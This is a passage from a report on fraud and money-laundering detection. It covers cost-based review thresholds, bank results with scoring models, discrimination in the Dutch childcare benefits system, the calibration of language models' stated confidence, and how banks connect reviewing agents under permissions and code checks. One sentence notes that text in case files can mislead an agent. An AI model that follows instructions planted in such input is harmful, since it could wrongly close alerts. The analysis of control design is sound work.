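The upper limit falls sharply because releasing a fraud costs a hundred times as much as holding a good payment. Above a fraud probability of 6.4%, a $5 analyst who misses 10% of frauds loses the bank more by releasing frauds than the bank gains from releasing honest payments. A lower review price does little to raise this limit. An agent that costs $0.50 but misses 30% of frauds is worth using over a narrower range of fraud probabilities than the analyst. If the $5 analyst missed about 70% of frauds, no payment would be worth reviewing.

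These formulas assume that the reviewer errs equally often at every score, which is unlikely because some cases are harder than others. They also assume that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case.

### Whether scores beat rules

Jullum and colleagues tested their model against DNB's existing process, which starts from fixed rules. The test set held 4,967 transactions from the second half of 2016, of which the bank had reported 147. Investigators working down the model's ranking would have had to check 31.5% of the set to find 95% of the reported transactions, while the bank had checked 51.5% to find all of them. To compare the two at 95%, the researchers reduced the bank's figure to 48.9%, as if it had skipped one check in twenty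 at random. On that basis, the model would have saved 36% of the checks, or 51% if the target were 80% of the reported transactions.

*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the field, summarises this as 51% fewer manual reviews with 80% of suspicious cases detected. The summary makes the result sound better than it is, because a bank that adopted this setting would stop reporting one in five of the transactions it reports now.

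The test also could not show whether the model finds laundering that the rules miss. DNB investigated only transactions that had raised an alert, so any suspicious transactions the rules missed were counted as legitimate. The study supports the claim that a bank can file nearly the same reports with fewer reviews. The evidence for the claim that scores find more crime comes mainly from banks.

The best-known example is Dynamic Risk Assessment, which HSBC developed with Google and piloted in 2021. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports that the system checks about 980 million transactions a month and finds two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60% fewer false positive cases. The newest account, *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes an unnamed global bank whose system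 has the same name and history. It gives the same two figures and adds that investigations are about 50% faster and that the bank filed over 137,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025.

HSBC measured the two headline figures itself, according to a footnote on Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI* page. A second Google Cloud page breaks the gain down into twice as much crime found in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail. It also gives the 60% as a fall in all alerts, which is nearly the same as a fall in false alerts when almost every alert is false.

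If HSBC finds twice as much as before, its old system found at most half of what the bank now considers suspicious. In retail banking it found little more than a quarter. A bank whose rules already caught 80%, as in the worked example, could find at most 25% more. The improvement therefore depends heavily on how poor the old rules were, and HSBC's had been poor. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank for serious weaknesses in its monitoring between 2010 and 2018, according to FF News' *FCA fines HSBC Bank plc £63.9 Million for Deficient Transaction Monitoring Controls*. How far HSBC had repaired its rules by 2021 is unclear.

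O'Donogue (2025), in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*, reported that Nish Ranatunga, who heads HSBC's financial crime risk models, said the number of suspicious activity reports had more than doubled, but did not credit machine learning alone. These reports are also a weak measure of crime, since banks seldom learn what came of them.

Banks can use rules and models together. HSBC first used a model to score the output of its rules, and later made the model its main detector. A regional bank in the HKMA's report still runs its rules, but uses one model to rank their alerts and another to score each customer's overall behaviour. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) passed transactions through 70 to 100 rules, used a random forest to score alerts from the simpler rules, and tested closing the lowest-scoring alerts automatically. *Anti-Money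 Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) also uses a model to reduce false positives from a rule-based system.

This arrangement is easier to introduce, but a model that sees only alerts cannot find suspicious cases that raised no alert. Separating suspicious cases from the rest is also harder among alerts, because they resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary payments. In the DNB test, the AUC was 0.822 among alerts alone and 0.907 among all transactions.

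*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) described the scientific literature on these methods as still "relatively small and fragmented". Even so, a sound test supports the claim that scores reduce the number of reviews needed. The claim that scores find more crime is plausible, but the estimate of how much more comes from one bank's measurement of its own results.

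### Costs that are hard to price

The $20 in the cost rule might be enough when a hold only annoys the customer. A hold that makes someone miss a rent payment could do $1,000 of damage, which would raise the threshold from 1% to 33%. The customer bears most of that damage, so a bank that counts only its own costs will hold too many payments.

Nobody knows the true cost of a wrongful hold, but a bank that holds payments once the probability of fraud reaches 1% already acts as if a missed fraud were 99 times as bad as a wrongful hold, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. Writing the ratio down lets people dispute it. The bank can also check whether the unknown cost affects a decision. If the probability of fraud, p, is 40% and the loss from missing it, L, is $2,000, holding is right as long as a wrongful hold costs less than about $1,333. The bank therefore doesn't need to settle whether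 that cost, c, is $20 or $200.

Specialists get these costs wrong too. Elkan cites a widely used German credit dataset whose published costs are 1 for refusing a good borrower and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two costs should be equal, because the bank's cash flow is the same whichever borrower it refuses.

### Criminals adapt and models age

A model's scores do not stay calibrated. If the fraud rate doubles and nothing else changes, a payment that scores 1% has a true probability of about 2%, and Elkan's method corrects the scores with a single number. If criminals switch to a new method, their payments may get low scores, and the bank needs new labelled cases to retrain the model. Such cases are scarce because analysts mostly see what the old model flagged.

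Rules also become outdated, and TD Bank added none for about eight years. It is less certain how often criminals learn a bank's thresholds. If they did, there should be a surplus of transactions just below each threshold. *Searching for Smurfs* (2025) tested for this by comparing the amounts in real transactions from a Danish bank with a smooth curve, and found no sign of a surplus. This is mildly reassuring about that one bank, but it does not prove that the bank's monitoring works.

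After retraining, a model may give the same payment a different score, so an old threshold may suddenly flag far more or fewer payments. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) proposes tying each threshold to the share of harmless transactions it flags and keeping that share constant across versions, which keeps the number of false alerts steady. But the adjusted score represents a false positive rate instead of a probability of fraud, so a bank cannot use it in the cost rule.

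### Unequal error rates

Even a model whose probabilities are right for every group can burden harmless customers in one group more than in another. Suppose it gives each customer a score of either 1% or 20%, and the bank investigates everyone who scores 20%. In one group of 10,000 customers, 1,000 get the higher score and 800 of them are harmless, which is 8% of the group's 9,710 harmless customers. In another group of 10,000, 3,000 get the higher score and 2,400 of them are harmless, or 26% of 9,330. Harmless customers in the second group are about three times as likely to be investigated.

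The bank could set a higher threshold for the second group, but it would then treat people with the same probability differently. No statistical method removes this choice. The choice matters much more if an investigation freezes an account than if an analyst reads a file for ten minutes.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score how likely childcare benefit applications were to be inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Dutch News (2021) reported that Amnesty's researchers found one input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". When the model flagged someone, a civil servant had to review the case but got no information about why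 the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). Families broke up under the strain, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The Dutch data protection authority called the processing of second nationality "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. According to Enforcement Tracker, the fine also covered the use of nationality for automatic classification in the risk system.

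The model contributed to this harm, but officials made the accusations, and the country's highest administrative court upheld judgments against the parents. Better calibration would not have prevented the harm, because the model estimated the risk of an inaccurate application, and many people who fill in a form wrongly are not committing fraud.

Calibration also depends on the records used to measure it. If officials check foreign applicants more strictly, they record more of those applicants' mistakes. A model trained on these records gives foreign applicants higher scores, which leads officials to check them even more often. The model's probabilities can match the records perfectly even though the records reflect this uneven checking. Amnesty describes this kind of loop in the Dutch system. A bank that trains a model on its analysts' past reports runs the same risk.

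The cost rule would have been a reason not to treat a high score as proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongful fraud finding does €50,000 of damage to a family and a missed fraud costs the state €10,000. The probability of fraud would then have to exceed 83% to justify a finding. A much lower probability could justify a phone call, but only evidence about the individual family could support an accusation.

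Removing nationality from a model's inputs is not enough to make it fair. Lighthouse Reports tested Rotterdam's welfare fraud model with invented profiles, and a migrant man's score rose further when the journalists changed the profile to a young man who spoke poor Dutch. Simple criteria can also be unfair. DataGuidance's *AP finds DUO use of algorithms in education discriminatory* reports that in 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that the student finance agency had broken data protection law with an algorithm that assessed students on criteria such as their type of education. France's family benefits agency deals with biased records better by training its models on households that it investigated at random, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*. This prevents earlier decisions about whom to investigate from skewing the training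 data, although honest people in some groups may still face more investigations than others.

The main objection to such models is discrimination, not their high share of false alerts. In Denmark, 90% of the cases opened because of a welfare model based partly on nationality turned out not to be fraud, according to an Amnesty report covered by Fortune (2024). The implied precision of 10% is better than most money-laundering rules achieve, but the Danish model is objectionable because it singles people out by nationality for an investigation that could cost them their income. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

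### A language model's stated confidence

A reviewing agent's stated confidence may be too high to use as p. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but their average accuracy was 79%.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, a model had to guess the age at which a person would die and state the chance that its guess was close enough. The researchers checked the stated chances against official life tables. When the guess had to fall within a year of the truth, the average stated chance was 34.2%, but the actual chance was 9.6%. Models that reason before answering did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15 for ordinary chat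 models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a Brier score of 0.103, about level with the 0.105 of a human volunteer. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from picking one of four answers at random and stating 25% every time. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a firm cannot infer good calibration from a high score on an ordinary benchmark. Small models can be worse still. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong.

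Some results are more encouraging. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with a calibration error of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. The panels had closely related results to work from, which a fraud team facing a new scheme would not have. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models carry an internal signal of whether their answer is right, and that adjusting the stated confidence to match it improves calibration by a factor of four to seven. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

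Conventional models may also remain better at ranking cases. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri et al., 2025) found that a standard statistical model reached an AUC of 0.73 on loan defaults, while the best of three small language models reached 0.67. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a language model without access to further evidence also ranked money-laundering alerts worse than standard models did.

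Fraud decisions need finer probabilities than most of these tests measure. At $5 a review, the bank has to distinguish a payment with a 0.1% chance of fraud from one with a 0.5% chance. In the life expectancy test, chat models gave rounded figures in 91% of their answers, and figures such as 1% or 5% are too coarse to separate payments above 0.25% from those below it. A firm can treat the stated confidence as a raw score and recalibrate it, but it needs many cases with known outcomes. If the true rate is 0.25%, a sample of 10,000 payments contains about 25 frauds, and chance could easily make that 15 or 35. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that the work needed to check calibration grows without limit as errors become rarer, and that no method can guarantee the result without known outcomes, even if a second language model acts as the judge.

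## How a reviewing agent is connected to a rule-based system

A language model's stated confidence is a poor basis for closing an alert, so a bank that uses an agent has to control it by deciding which records it can open, which decisions it can make, and what ordinary software checks afterwards. Banks usually keep their existing rules. KPMG's *Mind the gaps*, which draws on interviews with 20 compliance leaders in US banking in early 2026, found that banks add AI to individual steps of their existing systems instead of replacing them, largely because they are wary of exposing customer data. Most banks therefore have to choose where to attach an agent and how much to let it do.

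### What makes a system an agent

Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. Systems differ in what they may look up, decide and change.

| System | Looks up | Decides | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Nothing beyond its fixed inputs | Nothing, it returns a number | Nothing |
| Chatbot | What the user supplies or asks it to search | Nothing, the user reads the answer | Nothing |
| Scripted workflow | The same records in the same order | Whatever its written conditions settle | Whatever its author programmed |
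| Reviewing agent | Records it selects as the review proceeds | A recommendation or a disposition | Only what its permissions allow |

In the gardener's case, a script always fetches last spring's deposits. An agent that finds a large payment from a landscaping company can go on to look up that company, but it may also skip this step, whereas a script written to include the step would always run it.

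Some definitions of agentic AI require more independence. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) describes it as systems that can make and execute decisions without ongoing human engagement. Many of the agents that banks now use for investigations don't meet this definition because they only make recommendations.

The language model inside an agent produces only text. Its developers give it instructions and a list of tools, which are small programs that each do one thing, such as returning a customer's cash deposits between two dates. To get the deposits, the model writes a request in a set format. Ordinary software checks the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model submits its findings or reaches a limit on the number of steps. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance*,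 the payments company Stripe first divides each review into smaller tasks, then uses a common version of this loop called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool requests.

The model can act only by requesting the use of tools, so a firm can limit it in code. The model may fail to follow the instruction "do not close sanctions alerts", but it cannot close them if it has no tool for doing so.

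Many working agents are partly scripts. OnePay, a US consumer finance company, at first gave its agent for investigating money laundering loose instructions, and the agent skipped data sources or jumped to conclusions. The company then set a fixed order of work. The agent now gathers all the internal records, analyses them without fetching more, searches the web and writes its report. OnePay says this greatly improved the investigations, though it gives no figures. The fixed order also loses some of an agent's advantage over a script, because the agent cannot go back for another internal record if it notices an odd payment during the analysis.

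### Four places for an agent

An agent can look for suspicious activity before any rule raises an alert. A language model is too slow for the first check on a card payment, and at $0.50 a review, reading every transaction in the worked example would cost $500,000. An agent is more useful for material that rules cannot process. The payments company dLocal has an agent browse merchants' websites for prohibited and counterfeit goods, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How dLocal automated compliance reviews using Amazon Quick Automate*. In a bank, the existing rules would still run on every transaction. If the agent can only add alerts, each false alarm leads to one needless review. Its mistakes are far more serious if it can also suppress alerts, because nobody reviews a suppressed alert. U.S. Bank's 90-day rule suppressed thousands of useful alerts.

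At first review, the agent takes an alert that a rule has raised and either closes it or passes it on. Nasdaq Verafin, which makes financial crime software, sells an agent that does this for sanctions alerts. According to the company's *Agentic AI Ushering in a New Era for Sanctions Compliance* (2025), the agent labels each alert "Acknowledge" or "Review", summarises the evidence and fills in the documentation. The rule that raises the alert stays deterministic, and the conditions under which the agent may close it can be deterministic too. A needless escalation takes up some of an investigator's time, but an alert closed by mistake is usually not looked at again. If an agent closes 9,000 of the 10,000 alerts in the worked example and misses 5% of the suspicious ones, ten of the closed alerts are suspicious.

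Once an alert has become a case, an agent can gather the evidence and draft the findings for an investigator. KPMG's interviews suggest that such tools cut the time needed to prepare a case summary from 45 minutes to seconds, and fill in 50 to 70% of the narrative in suspicious activity reports. The filing deadline, the report form and the requirement for a person's approval don't change. The investigator can correct the agent's mistakes, but omissions are much harder to see than wrong amounts, which anyone can check against the account. If the agent never opened a related account, nothing in the draft will show that it was missed.

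The agent can also read closed cases and draft new rules, which the existing engine runs once people have approved them. Sumsub, an identity verification company, lets AI agents propose changes to a client's configuration. Its system first runs each change in an isolated test environment, and a designated person must approve it before it goes live, according to BriefGlance's article about the product, *AI Now Builds Our Financial Guardrails. Are We Ready to Trust It?* Daily monitoring then stays entirely deterministic. A bad rule causes the same error on every transaction it covers, so a mistake here could do more damage than one anywhere else. But the bank has a good chance of finding the mistake before it does harm, because it can test the rule exactly and run it on last year's data. Such a test would have shown TD Bank that its Zelle rules could hardly ever raise an alert.

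Proposing rules is probably the safest of these uses, since no customer's case depends directly on what the model writes. But it helps only a bank that wants more rules. TD Bank's executives, for example, turned down rules that its employees had proposed.

### From alert to disposition

At first review, a careful connection starts from the case system, the software analysts normally use to work through their queue. When a rule raises an alert, the case system sends the agent's software the alert number, the rule and its version, the customer and the transactions involved. OnePay's platform starts investigations automatically in this way. The agent's software should open a new session for each alert so that nothing from one customer's file carries over into the next.

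The agent then requests records, so it needs read access to the customer file, the transactions, earlier alerts and the bank's written policies. It should have its own login so that the bank can tell its activity from an analyst's. Its permissions should be narrow. For example, the tool that returns deposits should reject any customer number that isn't linked to the alert. The agent has no reason to move money or edit the customer file, and it should not be able to message customers, because US law forbids a bank to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report. Web searches also need care because the search terms leave the bank.

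Even the right records can be wrong. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* notes that banks have rarely updated the information they collect when a customer opens an account, so a risk rating could stay the same for years. An agent that compares this month's deposits with an old estimate of turnover may find a discrepancy only because the estimate is out of date. Text in a case file, such as a payment reference or an uploaded document, can also mislead an agent, whether or not the writer intended it to.

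OnePay puts its compliance procedures directly into the agent's instructions. When the agent misapplied a procedure, the company almost always found that the procedure was ambiguous. This explanation is convenient for the agent's developers, but it is plausible, because analysts can settle an ambiguity by asking a colleague, and the written procedure may never change.

When the agent has finished, it fills in a fixed form with its recommendation, the reasons, the supporting evidence with record numbers, any evidence against them, and whatever it could not find out. Contrary evidence and gaps have their own fields so that a person can see when the agent has left them empty. A model that must give only a recommendation and reasons can leave out whatever does not support them.

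Ordinary code then checks that every field on the form is complete, each cited record exists, the agent opened that record during this review, and the amounts match. Next, it applies rules that the agent cannot override, such as "never close a sanctions match alone" or "never close an alert on a customer who is under investigation". These rules should use the bank's own records. If the sanctions rule depends on the alert type that the agent entered on the form, one wrong entry could let the agent close a sanctions match alone.

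A bank can therefore guarantee some of the system's behavior, such as that no sanctions match closes without a person involved, even though it can't guarantee what the model will write. But this works only for rules that someone can write as a condition in code. Code can check that a payment exists, for example, but not whether the payment explains the cash.

Finally, the system closes the alert, escalates it to an investigator or defers it to an analyst, who decides it instead of the agent. After a timeout, a failed lookup or a faulty form, the system should try again or defer the alert, but never close it. The system logs every request, result, check and decision.

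### A bakery whose cash deposits triple

All the records in this example are invented. A bank monitors business customers with this rule:

> For each business customer *c* and calendar month *m*, let C(*c*, *m*) be the total cash deposited, and let A(*c*, *m*) be the average monthly total over the six months before *m*. Raise an alert if C(*c*, *m*) ≥ $20,000 and C(*c*, *m*) ≥ 2.5 × A(*c*, *m*).

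A bakery usually deposits about $12,000 in cash a month, but in June it deposits $36,000. That is more than both $20,000 and 2.5 times the usual amount ($30,000), so the rule raises an alert. The agent makes eight queries.

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Customer file | Bakery with one shop; expected cash of $10,000 to $15,000 a month, last updated in March 2023 |
| Cash deposits | Nine in June, the largest $4,800; total for June last year $12,500 |
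| Card takings | $31,000 in June; average $30,000 |
| Outgoing payments | $12,000 to suppliers in June, average $10,500; $600 to a street market on May 28 |
| Branch notes | On June 2 the owner mentioned taking a Saturday market stall for the summer |
| Earlier alerts | None |
| Policy on cash businesses | A reviewer may close an alert if a documented change in the business explains the increase |
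| Web search for the bakery's name | The market's website lists the bakery as a stallholder |

It then submits this form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Close |
| Reason | A new market stall explains the increase in cash |
| Evidence for | Branch note of June 2; payment of $600 to the market; the market's website |
| Evidence against | Supplier payments rose by only 14%; cash did not rise last June |
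| Gaps | No sales records from the stall; expected turnover is out of date |
| Policy applied | Documented change in the business |

The code confirms that every field is complete and that the agent opened every record it cited. The amounts match. The alert does not involve sanctions, and the customer is not under investigation. The last check fails because the cash exceeds $25,000, the limit above which this bank does not let the agent close an alert alone. The system defers the alert to an analyst and attaches the form.

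The analyst starts with the evidence against closing the alert. In an ordinary month the bakery takes $42,000 in cash and card payments and pays its suppliers $10,500, or 25% of its takings. At that ratio, June's supplier payments of $12,000 would support sales of about $48,000. The bakery took $67,000, so about $19,000 has no matching supplier payments. There may be an innocent reason: the owner may have paid a supplier in cash, or June's invoices may fall due in July. But the stall alone does not explain the money, so the analyst escalates the alert. The case system records "escalate" as the disposition and keeps the agent's recommendation to close beside it.

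In this example, the agent found all the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them, an error that none of the checks on the form could detect. The $25,000 limit stopped the closure only because the amount was large. A bakery two-thirds the size, whose cash rose from $8,000 to $24,000, would have triggered the same rule but stayed under the limit, and the system would have closed the alert on the same weak reasoning.

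The bank could now add a sensible rule that compares a shop's takings with its supplier payments. A few lines of code could run it on every retail customer without an agent. But the rule wouldn't catch someone who launders money through a business that buys few supplies, such as a car wash.

### An invoice that does not match its purchase order

The same connection works in an accounts department. In another invented case, a manufacturer orders 500 steel brackets at $12 each on June 1, for a total of $6,000. The supplier's invoice is for 500 brackets at $12.60 each plus $150 for freight, a total of $6,450. The accounting system holds any invoice that exceeds its purchase order by more than 2%. This one is 7.5% over, so the system holds it and calls the agent.

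The agent reads the order, the warehouse receipt, the contract and the correspondence with the supplier. The warehouse received only 480 brackets. The supplier announced the higher price in a letter dated May 12, but under the contract, an increase applies only to orders placed at least 30 days after notice, so from June 11. The buyer also pays for freight under the contract, and the carrier's bill for $150 is on file. The agent therefore recommends paying 480 × $12 + $150 = $5,910 and disputing the other $540. It cites the supplier's letter, which gives no start date for the new price, as evidence against its recommendation. Under gaps, it notes that the 20 missing brackets may be on their way.

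The code repeats the arithmetic and confirms that the cited documents exist. It also enforces two fixed rules: the agent may not release a payment above $5,000, and it may never change a supplier's bank details, since criminals often send false details to divert payments. This payment is above $5,000, so the system sends the invoice to a clerk. The clerk reads the clause on price increases, approves the payment of $5,910 and asks the supplier about the rest.

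A company can safely permit an agent to write to a supplier about a disputed invoice, whereas a bank's agent could tip off a suspect by writing to them.

Invoices are also easier to decide, because once someone has established which price applies and how many brackets arrived, the rest is arithmetic. The agent's main contribution is reading the contract and the letter. If the company stored its contract terms as data, a script could handle the whole case. Mistakes also come to light more often, especially underpayments, because a supplier who receives too little will complain, while one who receives too much may keep quiet.

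### Agents that leave the decision to people

FIS, which supplies core software to banks, announced in May 2026 that it was building a Financial Crimes AI Agent with Anthropic, based on Claude models. BMO and Amalgamated Bank would be among the first to deploy it. FIS (2026) said that when a case opens, the agent would, without approval, collect evidence from the bank's core systems, compare the activity with known patterns of laundering and bring the riskiest cases to investigators' attention. The agent would use open standards to connect to banks that run other companies' core systems. FIS would keep the audit records for all these banks on its own infrastructure.

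According to FIS's announcement, the agent would assist investigators, who would make every decision. In the same announcement, however, FIS's chief executive, Stephanie Ferris, said that every bank wants AI "that acts, not just assists".

FIS met its schedule for general release, announcing on October 16, 2026, that its AML Investigations Agent was commercially available, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The agent appears to be the May product under a new name. In May, FIS planned to offer it to its own clients, but it is now open to all US banks, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026).

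In May, FIS promised to shorten investigations from "hours to minutes" in one passage and from "days to minutes" in another. It said it would evaluate the agent on cost per case, the amount of low-value manual work and review time. An agent could do well on all three measures while producing inaccurate case files.

OnePay's agent has similar limits. It can start an investigation, read internal records, search the web and recommend a disposition, but a human analyst makes every final decision. Stripe also keeps people in charge of its reviews, with approval steps that it can configure.

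### Agents that close cases alone

Nasdaq Verafin gives its agents more freedom. In 2025 it described its sanctions agent as handling most alerts on its own, and Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce* advertises a cut of up to 90% in the work of reviewing alerts. A bank can run these agents on top of another vendor's monitoring system, so it can keep its existing rules. The company says the design keeps humans in the loop, and it offers reports on the agents' performance. Someone who only reads these reports is on the loop rather than in it, because the agent has already resolved the alerts.

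First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, uses the sanctions agent and another agent for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on riskier customers. Nasdaq Verafin's customer case study, *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, reports that the bank cut the time it spends on these two kinds of alert by 50%. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) also reports the bank's statement that agents had halved research time. This saving is large but well below the advertised maximum.

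Nasdaq announced an agent that is due to start reviewing money-laundering alerts in the second half of 2026, initially focusing on cash structuring. The same expansion would let the software record alert dispositions automatically, according to IT Digest's *Nasdaq Verafin Expands Agentic AI Workforce to Fight Financial Crime*.

KPMG says that regulators will not accept AI as the final actor on a case. It quotes a bank executive who said that a computer cannot be "the last actor" in the log when a bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. But KPMG also reports that agents are eliminating 80 to 90% of false alerts in sanctions screening. Both can be true if banks let software dismiss false name matches but require a person to decide whether to file a report. KPMG sells the services of human investigators along with the AI, so it has a commercial reason to stress the need for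 people.

Outside banking, Amazon uses agents to help screen about two billion transactions a day across more than 160 of its businesses. A screening engine first looks for potential matches, and a machine-learning filter removes some of them. Agents investigate the rest. Separate agents compare names, compare addresses and determine whether a match concerns a person or a company. Amazon says that the agents produce a final decision and that people are needed only in rare cases, when the evidence is insufficient or the circumstances are exceptional. However, the system automates 60% of cases, according to AWS News Feed's *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening of billions* (2025), so human review is not rare if people handle the other 40%.

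At dLocal, the agent classifies each merchant as approved or rejected, or records that the website was inaccessible. Rejected merchants go to a person. The agent completes 75% of reviews without human involvement, according to AWS News Feed's *How dLocal automated compliance reviews using Amazon Quick Automate* (2025). Human review can therefore catch wrongful rejections but not the wrongful approvals that let prohibited goods through. The system reduces this risk somewhat by checking whether approved merchants have since added prohibited items. But if the agent overlooked a product the first time because of how the site described it, it may well overlook it again.

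## How accurate reviewing agents are

The argument for replacement depends on a third premise, that an agent closing alerts makes no more mistakes than the analysts whose work it takes over. The public evidence does not settle whether this is true. Vendors compare their agents with analysts' earlier decisions, while academic studies mostly compare agents with rules, statistical models or other agents. In those studies, even recent language models miss a lot, ordinary statistical models sometimes beat them, and the way developers organise an agent's work can matter as much as the model it uses.

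### What counts as the right answer

To measure accuracy, a bank needs alerts whose correct disposition it knows. It has plenty of past decisions by its own analysts, but some of these are wrong. According to the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, there is "no gold standard for labels" in this field. Banks may count a case as positive if an analyst escalated it, if the bank reported it or if the bank dropped the customer, and the later steps are not necessarily more accurate.

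Crimes later confirmed by the authorities are better evidence, but banks hear about few of them, mostly ones they reported themselves. A test on these cases measures how well an agent recognises crime that analysts have already caught.

Planted cases have known answers because somebody wrote them or a simulator generated them. They test whether an agent finds what their author had in mind, and they can contain accidental clues. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, found such a clue in PaySim, a synthetic dataset of mobile payments. The change in the sender's balance matched the payment amount in 99.45% of frauds but in only 21.3% of legitimate payments. A model scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure of ranking with these balances and about 0.77 without them.

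### Agreement of 98%

In the worked example, 200 of the 10,000 alerts are truly suspicious. Two very different agents can each agree with a perfect reviewer on 98% of all the alerts.

| | Agent that closes everything | Agent with some skill |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 0 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 0 of 9,800 | 180 of 9,800 |
| Agreement with a perfect reviewer | 98% | 98% |
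| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.63 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label, then

> κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *AStockArena* (2026), a test of AI agents that make investment decisions, two sets of labels matched on 94.4% of 1,293 items. Kappa was only 0.49, because nearly every item had the same label and chance alone would have produced 89.1% agreement. Gwet's AC1, another standard correction for chance, was 0.94 for almost the same comparison. A vendor could choose whichever coefficient looks better, so the counts in the first two rows of the table are more useful than either.

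In a recent pilot, SymphonyAI, which sells compliance software, tested its agents on sanctions alerts at a large US financial institution. RegTech Analyst's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%* reports that the agents agreed with investigators on more than 98% of decisions and reduced false positives by 99%. Fifty agents working at once processed over 300 alerts an hour, while a manual review often took more than 100 minutes.

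True matches are so rare in sanctions screening that an agent that closed every alert could equal or beat SymphonyAI's figures for agreement, false positives and workload. SymphonyAI's agents probably did better than such an agent, since they escalated alerts when they lacked evidence. To show this, the company would have to publish how many alerts the agents decided, how many of those were true matches, and how many of the true matches the agents escalated. It would also have to say whether the investigators decided before seeing the agent's answer, how it counted alerts that the agents passed to a person, and whether the agent or the investigator was right when they disagreed.

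Another vendor, Hawk, reports the two kinds of error separately. Its *AML Investigative Agent* (2026) describes a test on three months of old money-laundering alerts at Alviere, a financial services company. The agent escalated every confirmed true positive and recommended closing 98% of the alerts that analysts had judged false. In the worked example, such an agent would send people 396 of the 10,000 alerts, including all 200 suspicious ones and 196 harmless ones.

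That would be an extraordinary result, but Hawk doesn't give the number of true positives. If there were only ten, an agent that misses a quarter of suspicious cases would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all.

Hawk's agent also flagged several alerts that Alviere came to regard as suspicious. One began with a $500 transfer and led to a network that moved cash to Mexico. A comparison with the analysts' original decisions would count such a find as an error by the agent, so Alviere had to review the alert again to recognise it as a success. But if Alviere reviewed only the alerts on which the agent and the analysts disagreed, it would have missed any that both had wrongly closed. The test therefore doesn't fully support the document's claim of "Greater Decision Accuracy than Analysts Alone".

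### How often people disagree

Banks do not seem to publish how often two of their analysts decide the same alert differently, but evidence from similar tasks suggests that it happens often. For *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), two people trained in digital forensics labelled the techniques that fraudsters had used in 228 reported cases. Their average kappa was 0.68, which is respectable but well short of full agreement. A language model reached 0.69 with the human labels, about the same as the agreement between the two people. *RiskTagger* (2025), which tests an agent on accounts involved in crypto laundering, uses a majority vote of experts to set the correct labels because such judgments are "contextual and subjective".

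Analysts' mistakes limit what a comparison with them can prove about an agent's accuracy. Suppose the analysts in the worked example wrongly close 20 of the 200 suspicious alerts and wrongly escalate 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones. A perfect agent would disagree with them on those 118 alerts and score 98.8% for agreement, while an agent that copied all their mistakes would score 100%.

### Comparing names

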